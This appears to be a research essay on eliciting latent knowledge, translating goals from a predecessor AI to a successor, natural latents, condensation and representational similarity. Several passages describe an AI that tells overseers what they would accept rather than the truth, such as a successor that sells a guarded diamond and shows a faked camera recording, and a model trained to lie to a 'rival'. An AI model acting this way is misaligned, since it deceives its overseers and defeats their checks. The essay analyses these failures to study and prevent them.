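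Christiano and colleagues first looked for better training data. One person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator might think of three and exploit one, and so know that the picture was false, while the observer thought of three others and noticed nothing. A reporter that simulated the observer would then get the answer wrong. A reporter that simulated an ideally careful human, who checked all hundred weaknesses, would get it right, but it would still miss any attack that depended on physics no human understood. If AI assistants taught people more science, people could recognize more attacks, but still not those that depended on physics they hadn't learned.

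The limit matters most when the AI's concepts are far from human ones. Christiano and colleagues describe three such mismatches: a different physics, higher-level abstractions and messy internal workings. The AI that predicts society without representing individuals should still be able to predict what individuals will say, so it could easily answer questions by simulating them. If an AI's workings are messy, there may be no short translation, and it is then unclear whether its words express what it has worked out or only predict what a person would say.

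### Penalties and their counterexamples

Since the two reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues considered choosing between them by how they work. They added a penalty for some feature they expected the human simulator to have, then tried to describe a world in which training with the penalty would still produce the wrong reporter. They reject a method if they find even one such world, because they want a method that works however the AI turns out to think.

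A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator when the predictor's ontology is close to the human one, but as the two ontologies get further apart, at some point it becomes simpler to simulate the human. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, which has a fixed size. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones, but this dictionary grows with the distance between the ontologies. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the dictionary needs only a short entry for "person". The entry gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer still for fields.

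A penalty on computation time has a better chance of favoring the translator. The simulator must reason through the human model for each question, whereas the translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. A bigger predictor computes more in advance, so this advantage might last as AI systems grow. But the penalty can fail if the training questions are easy for a human-like reasoner. The simulator then needs only a modest, fixed amount of computation, while a translator that has to consult a large part of a model with 10¹³ variables is slow. Harder training questions would help only if the translator could answer them and the simulator couldn't do so quickly. Neither could read an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever set of questions would work.

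The penalty on inconsistency compares answers across situations. For example, two break-ins might be nearly identical except that the camera tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. To avoid the penalty, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of situations, and telling the truth might be easier. But a reporter could instead learn to give whatever answers pass the human's consistency checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. The work it takes depends mainly on the human's model, so for a large enough predictor it could again be less work than translating. They consider this argument far from conclusive.

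The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. *ELK prize results* describes the main proposals and gives a counterexample to each. One family of proposals rewards a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer for any two worlds that look alike. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

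Another proposal requires small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers. Suppose a thief raises a false screen in front of the camera, taking half as long on each attempt, until the tenth attempt fits between two frames of the video and the camera misses it. Between the ninth attempt and the tenth, the direct translator's answer hardly changes, but the human simulator's answer flips. The proposal works if similar worlds have similar representations inside the predictor. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the representation while greatly changing the world it describes, so the direct translator's answer changes abruptly instead of the human simulator's.

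These counterexamples show that each penalty depends on an assumption about how the predictor works, and someone would need to check that assumption before relying on the penalty. The counterexamples describe possible worlds and don't show how often real training would go wrong.

### Applying the problem to succession

Christiano and colleagues' set-up, in which a human questions an AI, also applies to a predecessor and its successor. The predecessor's model replaces the human's, and the successor's model replaces the predictor. The reporter answers questions in the predecessor's terms by reading the successor's internal state, which makes it a goal translator. In de Blanc's notation, it supplies the map φ from new states to old ones. A direct translator maps a new state to what the successor's model implies in the predecessor's terms, while a predecessor simulator maps it to what the predecessor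 would have believed.

Suppose the predecessor's goal is worth 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. The successor can either guard the diamond, which keeps it safe with probability 0.95, or sell it and show the camera a recording, which would leave the predecessor 99% sure that the diamond was still there. With the direct translator, guarding scores 0.95 and selling scores 0. With the predecessor simulator, selling scores 0.99, so the successor sells. It now aims to keep the predecessor convinced that the diamond is there, even though the reporter agreed with the predecessor in every case that anyone had checked.

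The two reporters can also give different answers about a concept the successor no longer uses. Christiano and colleagues discuss people who explain influenza by *miasma*, or bad air, and an AI that explains it by viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that the word was meant to explain. If a poisoner used the guest list to make the same ten people ill, it should answer that there was no miasma. A predecessor with the miasma theory would wrongly infer miasma from the poisonings, and a simulator of that predecessor would repeat the error.

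One advantage of succession is that a company can usually run the predecessor, whereas it can't run a copy of a human trainer. Engineers could fake the camera picture themselves, then compare the reporter's answers with the predecessor's. The comparison would reveal a reporter that shared the predecessor's mistakes. It wouldn't reveal one that used the predecessor's concepts but reasoned more carefully, for the same reason that the hundred camera weaknesses didn't help. The test also covers only tricks that engineers can think of and carry out.

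### Experiments with answers that coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduces this problem almost exactly in a small experiment. A language model is told a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". Jayabahu trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to recover the true bit. The answer the game calls for is always the opposite of the true bit with a rival but always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either.

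Jayabahu scored each probe by how often it ranked a case with a true bit of 1 above a case with a true bit of 0. Guessing gives 0.5. One model, trained by reward, lied to the rival in every test. Across three training runs, probes trained on ally conversations scored an average of 0.006 on rival conversations, so they almost always ranked the two cases in the wrong order. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

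The second group of probes had about twice as many examples, as well as correct labels for the rival conversations, so separating the two meanings may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have found a stored copy. Still, the experiment shows that perfect accuracy in training can be weak evidence of how a probe will do on other conversations. In another model, two probes were both perfect on ally conversations, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival conversations. The remedy was to label cases where the two candidate meanings disagree, but nobody knows how to label those cases for a SmartVault.

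*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the difficulty. It calls an agent an *evaluation simulator* if the agent gives the answers its checker would accept. If the checker makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the checker is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one capable agent over another may still produce an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer might label simple programs perfectly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. An AI trained on the simple programs could learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict.

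The theorem assumes that the AI and the people use the same variables, so different ontologies are not the source of the problem, though they can make it worse. The result for a perfect checker shows that dishonesty is possible but not that it is likely, and it applies only to methods that are indifferent between capable agents. A method that examined an agent's internal workings, or that had a built-in tendency towards honest agents, could do better. Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar view informally when they turned from improving the data to adding penalties.

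Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to create such a tendency by adding a label to each prompt that stated how easily the model's evaluator was swayed. They trained a language model to check one-digit sums and rewarded it for agreeing with users even when the users were wrong. The training labels described only evaluators who were at least moderately easy to sway, and the test label described one who couldn't be swayed at all. With the test label, the model accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training and 47.6% after training with shuffled labels. But in three of the nine training runs, the model didn't learn what was intended. The task also made generalising easy, because the researchers could describe exactly how their evaluator was flawed, which people can't do if their concepts leave out a whole class of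 attack.

Other results give some reason to think that "true" and "believed" are distinct inside a network. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones and another to identify claims that people of a past era believed. The two probes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, as one would hope if a reporter is to track the truth rather than somebody's beliefs. The paper warns that its truth probe may also respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes can generalise reasonably well from limited supervision and describes them as promising for eliciting latent knowledge. Neither finding covers facts that people cannot check, where a truth probe and a probe for plausible human belief would matter most and be hardest to tell apart.

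### How many cases need a right answer

Perhaps a reporter doesn't need to settle every philosophical puzzle about translation. Christiano and colleagues ask only for what they call *narrow* elicitation, which means correct answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking, in cases where anyone who understood the situation would find the answer clear. Their example is an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields. When asked whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago, it should answer yes, even though its model contains no lasting objects. If somebody has secretly swapped the chair for a copy, "nothing has happened" would be plainly wrong. That answer would also be plainly wrong if somebody had replaced the chair piece by piece, even though people can argue about whether it is still the same chair.

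They think this may be enough to use powerful AI safely. An AI that keeps people safe and leaves them time to think can let them decide the hard questions later. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong, so the AI should avoid such futures even before that question is settled.

This is a good reply to much of Quine's argument. Nobody guarding a diamond needs to know whether "diamond" means a diamond or a series of diamond stages, because a thief who takes one also takes the other. The reply also lowers the standard for a translation between AI systems, since two maps that disagree only about borderline cases could both be acceptable. But it doesn't help us choose between the direct translator and the simulator, because they disagree about whether a diamond is in a room, which is a clear question. It doesn't help with rooms A and B either,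 because there is nothing vague about which room a robot is in.

The reply also works better for some goals than for others. A successor that guards one diamond can reject any plan that leads outside the clear cases, but one that makes as much diamond as possible may find its largest gains in unclear cases, such as carbon-14. It could refuse those gains only if it recognised that the cases were unclear, and it can't learn that from the predecessor's concepts.

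## Conditions under which two world models must share a concept

Some concepts can be translated between world models in fewer ways than others. A translation could swap the robot's two identical rooms without anyone noticing, but a system probably can't predict what happens in a heated room without storing some equivalent of its temperature. If every system that predicts well must use certain concepts, a goal stated in those concepts should keep its meaning when the world model changes.

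### What values refer to

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why goals depend on such concepts. People mostly care about latent variables. A father wants his daughter to be happy and not just look happy, so his utility function takes her actual happiness as input rather than his estimate of it. But "happiness" is a variable in his world model, and it may not correspond to anything outside that model. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, an AI can't make them happy.

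An AI built to help a person whose world model has errors must either plan with that model and inherit its errors, or plan with its own, better model and face an ontological crisis.

Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. The person ranks worlds where mass graves appear in the news low, but ranks worlds with unreported massacres as high as peaceful ones, so the AI learns to keep massacres out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its possible actions instead, but people can't predict most of the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their world model at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern person's. The AI also can't learn everything a person values by watching their behavior, because they may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices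 will ever affect.

The pointers problem is to work out whether a latent variable corresponds to anything in the world or in another world model, and if so, to what. A latent variable for ghosts may correspond to nothing. One for trees is more likely to correspond to something, because examining one tree gives information about other trees. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice this pattern and use it to make predictions.

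### The hypothesis and the theorems

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this hope from trees to high-level concepts in general. It is an empirical claim about what learning systems do, so it could be true of some systems and false of others.

The theorems people cite in its support are conditional. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that if two world models meet certain conditions, a concept in one is a function of the concepts in the other. This result holds whether or not any trained system meets those conditions.

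Wentworth and Lorell have separate reasons for expecting minds to converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already narrowed down what a word could mean before they hear it. The concepts in the theorems would also be useful to many kinds of learner. They contain the least information that fully explains how two parts of the world are related, so a system that can pass only a little information from its inputs to its predictions would tend to store them. And because the system can work them out from either part alone, they suit one that has to cope with losing some of its inputs. Both arguments are informal. (How alike trained networks really are is a question for measurement.)

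### Two agents and two observables

The theorem concerns two agents, which we can take to be a predecessor and its successor. Both make predictions about two *observables*, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the states of two parts of a room. Each also has a latent variable, Λ for the predecessor and Λ′ for the successor. There are three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables*: the two agents give the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
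- *Mediation*: once we know the latent variable, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = *P*(*x*₁ | λ) *P*(*x*₂ | λ).
- *Redundancy*: either observable alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A *natural latent* is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Redundancy holds for two small regions some distance apart because the molecules in either one are enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Mediation holds because, once we know the temperature, knowing the exact motions in one region gives us almost no information about those in the other, since countless collisions have scrambled any other connection between them.

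A variable can have one property without the other. The positions and velocities of all the molecules in the first region mediate between the two regions, but we can't work them out from the second region. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant, except when the temperature is very close to 20. It doesn't mediate, because even if we already know that the gas is above 20 degrees, finding one region at 35 tells us that the other is at 35 too.

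The central theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Λ is redundant and Λ′ mediates, and fix a value of Λ′. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of Λ′ therefore goes with a single value of Λ, so Λ = *g*(Λ′) for some function *g*.

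Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse. Suppose the predecessor's latent Λ must be a function of the successor's latent, whichever mediating latent the successor uses. The successor could use *X*₁ itself, which mediates trivially because *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂ once *X*₁ is known. Λ must therefore be a function of *X*₁. The successor could also use *X*₂, so Λ must be a function of *X*₂ as well, which makes it redundant. Because Wentworth and Lorell already assume that Λ mediates, natural latents are the only mediating latents with a guaranteed translation. If both agents have natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other, so the two agents have the same variable under different names.

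Real cases are approximate, so the theorem has a version with errors, measured in bits. The *entropy* of a variable is the average number of bits it takes to write down its value, which is 1 for a fair coin. The redundancy error ε_red is the entropy that remains in Λ after we see one of the observables. The mediation error ε_med is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far *X*₁ and *X*₂ are from independent given Λ′. The entropy that remains in Λ once we know Λ′ is then at most

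ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always have the same majority unless the bias is close to one half. After seeing one batch, the remaining uncertainty about the other batch's majority is 0.058 bits on average. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. This bound can be halved, because the first batch gives its own majority with certainty and so only one of the two redundancy errors counts. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

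### From a shared concept to a shared goal

Suppose the predecessor's utility depends only on Λ, so *U* = *u*(Λ). If Λ is redundant and the successor's latent mediates between the same two observables, the successor can calculate the same utility as *u*(*g*(Λ′)). The function *g* maps the new concepts to the old ones, as de Blanc's φ does. But *g* gives each new value exactly one old counterpart, so the successor doesn't have to average over several, as de Blanc's method did to get 0.503 for the third place in the corridor.

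For example, if De Blanc's thermostat has a target of 20 degrees, *u* might be −|*T* − 20|, where *T* is the temperature. The successor may explain in any terms why the two ends of the room are equally warm. If its explanation is complete, temperature is a function of that explanation, and so is the goal. A goal that depends on several such concepts can carry over one concept at a time, each with its own pair of observables. The predecessor's concept doesn't have to be a full natural latent, since the proof uses only its redundancy. A goal of keeping the room above 20 degrees would also carry over.

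However, a successor can share a concept in this sense without having a separate variable for it. For example, its latent could be the list of every molecule's position and velocity in one half of the room. Temperature is a function of that list, but an engineer who looked inside the successor would find no component to label "temperature". The theorem doesn't limit how complicated *g* can be, and Sutter and colleagues showed that the existence of an arbitrarily complex map is weak evidence of anything.

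The theorem also proves that *g* exists without identifying it. The proof suggests that someone who had both models written out could compute *g* by taking a value of Λ′, having the successor's model generate an *X*₁ that is possible under that value, and applying the predecessor's rule *f*₁. But nobody has a list of a trained network's latent variables, or of the parts of the world that each one is about. Wentworth and Lorell likewise note that two agents trying to talk to each other still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

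The argument also implicitly assumes that the agents share a vocabulary. In the gas example, the observables are arrangements of molecules, so both agents must already be able to describe the world in terms of molecules. De Blanc's classical and quantum models have no such description in common. Both models can predict the readings of two thermometers, so we could use those as the observables instead. But then redundancy depends on the thermometers. If somebody holds a lighter to one of them, its reading no longer gives the temperature of the room.

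### Goals about things that leave no reliable trace

Many goals concern things that don't satisfy redundancy. For example, if rooms A and B look exactly alike, no observation reveals which one the robot is in, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a goal of being in room A.

The SmartVault has the same problem, though less obviously. Let *X*₁ be the camera picture and *X*₂ the reading of a scale under the diamond. On ordinary days, either one is enough to know whether the diamond is there. A thief who leaves a good replica of the right weight breaks redundancy, because both observables then give the wrong answer. If redundancy held without exception, the camera picture would always show whether the diamond was there. The direct translator and the human simulator would then never disagree, so it wouldn't matter which one training produced. The guarantee, when stated in terms of cameras and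 scales, therefore covers only cases where the translator and the simulator agree.

Choosing better observables can help. The arrangement of atoms in either half of the stone is enough to distinguish diamond from a glass replica, so whether the stone is diamond is close to a natural latent over the two halves. But the two systems would then have to make the same predictions about atoms, not just about pictures.

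The theorem can also translate some goals about things that don't exist, such as ghosts. Suppose a predecessor explains knocks in the attic and cold spots in the hall by a ghost, and its successor explains both by an open window. If the knocks and cold spots always occur together, "a ghost is present" is redundant over them. The successor's window variable mediates between them, so the theorem matches "a ghost is present" with "the window is open". The goal of keeping ghosts out of the house becomes the goal of keeping the window shut, which is probably what the owners would want. The goal of making the ghost happy can't be translated this way, because the ghost's mood made no difference to the knocks or the cold. This gives a partial test for the pointers problem. A variable that leaves separate, matching traces in the world has something to refer to, even if the predecessor was wrong about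 what it was.

A person's happiness is an intermediate case between the window and the ghost's mood. It affects what people say, how they sleep and how they treat their friends, but none of these effects is enough on its own to show that somebody is happy. Similarly, a forced smile can look like a real one. Wentworth's essay uses much the same example to show that values depend on what is happening inside things, even when those things look alike from the outside.

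### Approximate concepts and rare cases

Even a small amount of noise rules out exact natural latents. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example in which *X*₁ is a fair coin flip and *X*₂ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time *X*₂ is a fresh flip instead. The two share 0.955 bits of information, but no non-constant variable can be determined with certainty both from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone. Since *X*₁ = 0 can occur with either value of *X*₂, the function *f*₂, which computes the shared variable from *X*₂, must give the same answer for both values and is therefore constant.

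The two kinds of error also trade off against each other. In *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), the *remainder* of a concept is what one observable would still add to our knowledge of it after we had seen the other. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two remainders and *m* is the mediation error, then

*r*₁ + *r*₂ = *I*(Λ; *X*₁, *X*₂) − *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂) + *m*,

where *I* is the *mutual information* between two things, the number of bits that each one gives about the other. A concept that carries more information than the observables share leaves a remainder, and so does one that fails to explain everything they share. For two observables with a bell-curve distribution and a correlation just short of perfect, a concept that mediates exactly has a remainder of nearly half a bit on each side. If we allow some error of both kinds, the larger of the two still can't fall below about a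 fifth of a bit.

Wentworth and Lorell count the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two long runs of rolls, but this example also has a half-bit error. For someone who has seen one run, the second doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the runs are. The majority result in the coin example avoids most of this error because it is so coarse, but it also leaves much of the link between the batches unexplained for the same reason.

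Half a bit is often tolerable. In the die example, it means the error of an estimate from one run is about 1.4 times that of an estimate from both. Half a bit would barely affect a goal of keeping a room between 19 and 21 degrees, but a goal that depended on the sixth decimal place of the temperature might not carry over.

Bits are a poor guide to how much an error matters, though. Suppose the successor's latents correctly show whether a chemical plant is leaking in all but one of every 1,000 hours. This leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, less than a tenth of the bound in the coin example. If an ordinary hour of operation produces 1 unit of value and a missed leak loses 10,000, the errors reduce value by an average of 10 units an hour, ten times what the plant produces. Entropy doesn't reflect this loss because it weights each case only by its probability, not by its value under the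 goal. The errors can also become more frequent if the successor seeks out cases that a faulty translation scores highly.

### Successors that predict better

The theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions about the two observables, but a company usually replaces a system because the new one predicts better. Even the two models of de Blanc's corridor don't meet this condition. The four-place model predicts that the robot will get from the left end to the right end in three steps, while the five-place model predicts four.

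The agents need to agree only about the observations to which the theorem is applied, and may disagree about everything else. Suppose a predecessor treats water as an element, as chemists once did, and its successor knows that it is H2O. They make different predictions about what happens when an electric current passes through water. But they may agree about the temperatures at which one sample boils and another freezes, and the theorem can apply to that pair of observations. The predecessor's concept of water then carries over to the successor for boiling and freezing. The theorem would not determine how the concept applies to a liquid like Putnam's XYZ, if it boiled and froze exactly like water but gave off different gases under a current.

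*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that two agents can make nearly equal predictions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, without having nearly equal concepts. Suppose a cable carries a message of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each allows a chance of one in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, that the other is right. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is the amount of evidence needed to move from one view to the other. For the first agent, the message is a natural latent, since we can read it at either end of the cable. For the second, the two ends are unrelated, so an empty latent that contains no information is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. The two latents differ by a million bits. If the first agent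 were the second's predecessor and had a goal about what the message said, the second agent could not work out the message from its own latent.

This may not be a flaw. One reader in the essay's online discussion argued that a short report of a decisive experiment should sometimes change how a scientist divides up a whole subject. For example, two theories of brain activity might use entirely different concepts, and one result could settle which theory to keep. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that two agents in this position make different predictions, so they could in principle resolve the difference by experiment. With the cable, they would only have to send one message. This shows how the two agents could come to agree, but it doesn't show how to preserve a goal. If the experiment favours the successor, the predecessor's concept may have no counterpart.

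The essay on tiny mixtures offers a partial fix. It builds each agent's latent by drawing a new value for each variable in the data from the agent's own predictions, given the values of the other variables. In the cable example, these latents still differ by about a million bits, but the conclusions the agents draw about the data from any given value of the latent differ by only about 100 bits. A later addition to the essay proves a general bound of this sort, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

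Another approach gives both agents a *universal prior*, which assigns higher probability to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. According to the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, any difference between the agents' priors is then simply added to the error, and the tiny-mixtures problem disappears. That would help with two systems that start from different assumptions but describe the same data, though less when a successor has data that its predecessor never saw.

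### Condensation

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers one latent at a time, but concepts form connected systems. For example, "oak" depends on "tree", and a description of one branch depends on both. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) compares whole systems of concepts.

Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Putting everything in one notebook saves space overall, but the clerk then has to fetch all the text for every visitor. Keeping a separate notebook for each question duplicates whatever the answers have in common. The best arrangement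 stores common information once, in a notebook tagged with exactly the questions that need it.

In the mathematical version, the questions become given variables and the notebooks become latent variables. The *scope* of a latent is the set of given variables that it helps to determine. The *conditioned score* for a set of questions *Q* is

score(*Q*) = Σ *H*(*Y*_A | all latents whose scope contains *A* and more),

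where *H* is entropy, *Y*_A is the latent with scope *A*, and the sum covers every scope that overlaps *Q*. It uses conditional entropies because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the more specific ones, so a book on fluid mechanics needn't repeat the calculus. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the answers themselves. If it equals that entropy for every possible *Q*, the system is a *perfect condensation*.

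Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal chances. One bit gives the topic, and one more bit for each word gives the choice within the topic. The table shows how many bits each arrangement has to fetch:

| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
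|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic stored once for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Everything in one file | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the arrangement that stores the topic once for all three words matches the minimum every time. The topic is also a natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent once we know the topic. A natural latent over a set of variables is the simplest case of a condensation, in which all the variables share one latent and every other latent belongs to a single variable.

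By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, if two systems are perfect condensations of the same variables, then for any scope, the latent with that scope and all latents of wider scope together carry the same information in both systems. The individual latents may still differ. In Kirchner's example, one system might record whether the first word is one of "cat" and "hammer", while another records whether it is one of "cat" and "saw". Neither bit reveals anything about the other, but either bit together with the topic gives the word. If the first system's goal is for "cat" or "hammer" to come first, a successor that uses the second system's concepts could therefore preserve the goal, but only by calculating it from both its own bit and the topic. If the successor simply substituted its own bit for the first system's, it would get the goal wrong half the time.

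An approximate version of the theorem covers systems that score nearly as well as possible. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a related condition, *almost perfect condensation*, which requires only that a latent be recoverable from any large enough group of variables in its scope, not from each variable alone. If the scopes in both systems are also sufficiently different from one another, their latents should match one to one. If the scopes are too similar, each latent in one system is still determined by a small number of latents in the other.

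A random walk, in which a point moves one step left or right at random each second, shows why the weaker result matters. One system might summarise a long walk by recording where the point was at the halfway time, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide the time at slightly different moments. No record in the first system corresponds exactly to a record in the second, but a few records from the second are usually enough to estimate any one in the first well. That may be enough to translate a goal, since a goal about one old concept can depend on several new ones.

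The same essay describes cases that the theory doesn't yet handle well. For example, a system should be able to recover the rough shape of a tree in a picture without looking at any one branch. But a large branch is part of that shape, so a system that skipped that region would get the shape wrong. The strongest matching result requires a clear gap in scale between an object and its parts, which many real objects lack.

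Demski raises more basic limits. Some sets of variables have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. The score counts how much information must be fetched but not the computation needed to use it. The rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is artificial, though the results depend on it. As with natural latents, the two condensations must describe the same variables with the same probabilities, so a successor that makes different predictions is again a problem. The theory also describes a good system of concepts but not how to find one. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, but did not test whether two high-scoring systems end up with the same concepts.

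Someone also has to choose the given variables, and the choice affects which concepts count as shared. For example, a text can be divided into words, phrases or whole sections, and each division allows different scopes. Demski suggests treating the given variables as questions whose answers matter to us. For a predecessor's goal, the list would have to include every question the goal depends on, in terms that both systems can already understand.

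## Whether trained networks converge on the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two world models must share a concept. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks do share concepts. Researchers usually give two networks the same inputs, such as pictures or sentences, and compare the internal encodings. Each encoding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. *Representational similarity* is a score for how alike two networks' encodings of the same inputs are.

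We can't compare the lists number by number, because two networks may hold the same information in a different order or in lists of different lengths. So the scores compare relations between inputs, such as whether both networks encode a spaniel as more similar to a terrier than to a bus.

### Two ways to measure similarity

*Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap*, or mutual kNN, takes each input in turn and finds the *k* other inputs with the closest encodings in each network. If *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours for input *i*, the score over *n* inputs is

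(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

It is 1 if the networks agree about every neighbour, and about *k*/*n* if their encodings are unrelated.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. For each network we make a table whose entry for two inputs is the inner product of their encodings, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. We then shift the entries so that every row and column averages zero. If *K*_A and *K*_B are the resulting tables,

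CKA = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖).

The numerator is the inner product of the two tables, and the denominator removes the effect of their overall size. A score of 1 means the tables are identical apart from scale. If each encoding is a single number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

Suppose three networks encode six pictures as single numbers:

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
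|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wolf | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bus | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Van | 21 | 21 | 23 |
| Tractor | 23 | 200 | 21 |

A and B differ only in how far away they put the tractor. Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both, so mutual kNN with *k* = 1 is 1, but CKA is only 0.38. A and C both put the animals far from the vehicles, which gives a CKA of 0.97. But every picture has a different nearest neighbour in A and C, so mutual kNN is 0. Researchers who use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same networks, as several groups did in 2026.

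### The Platonic hypothesis

The dispute began when *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, and a good enough learner will recover the scene from either.

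Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that performed well on a standard set of tasks had more similar encodings than models that performed badly. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it agreed with the vision models about which picture-caption pairs were most similar to each other.

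"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons to expect trained networks to converge on similar encodings. Each new task rules out some encodings, so a network that can do many tasks has fewer to choose from. If there is a best encoding, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to represent it. And networks, especially large ones, tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. The paper also acknowledges that systems with different sensors may never converge completely, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Narrow training can also reduce the similarity. Vision models that had learned from captions matched language models unusually well, but less so after further training to classify pictures.

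*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations can't converge on a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. This is a fair objection to the Platonic metaphor, but translating a goal between two systems requires only that their representations converge with each other.

### How much of the similarity is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity even when their encodings are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of values that encode each input. When networks are wide and the inputs are few, CKA is well above zero by chance. The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks to compare, so they often try every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288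 pairs to compare, so the highest score will be high partly by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then found the best-matching layers again. They repeated this many times to get a threshold τ that unrelated encodings exceed only 5% of the time. They then replaced each score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if *s* was below τ. With a threshold of 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

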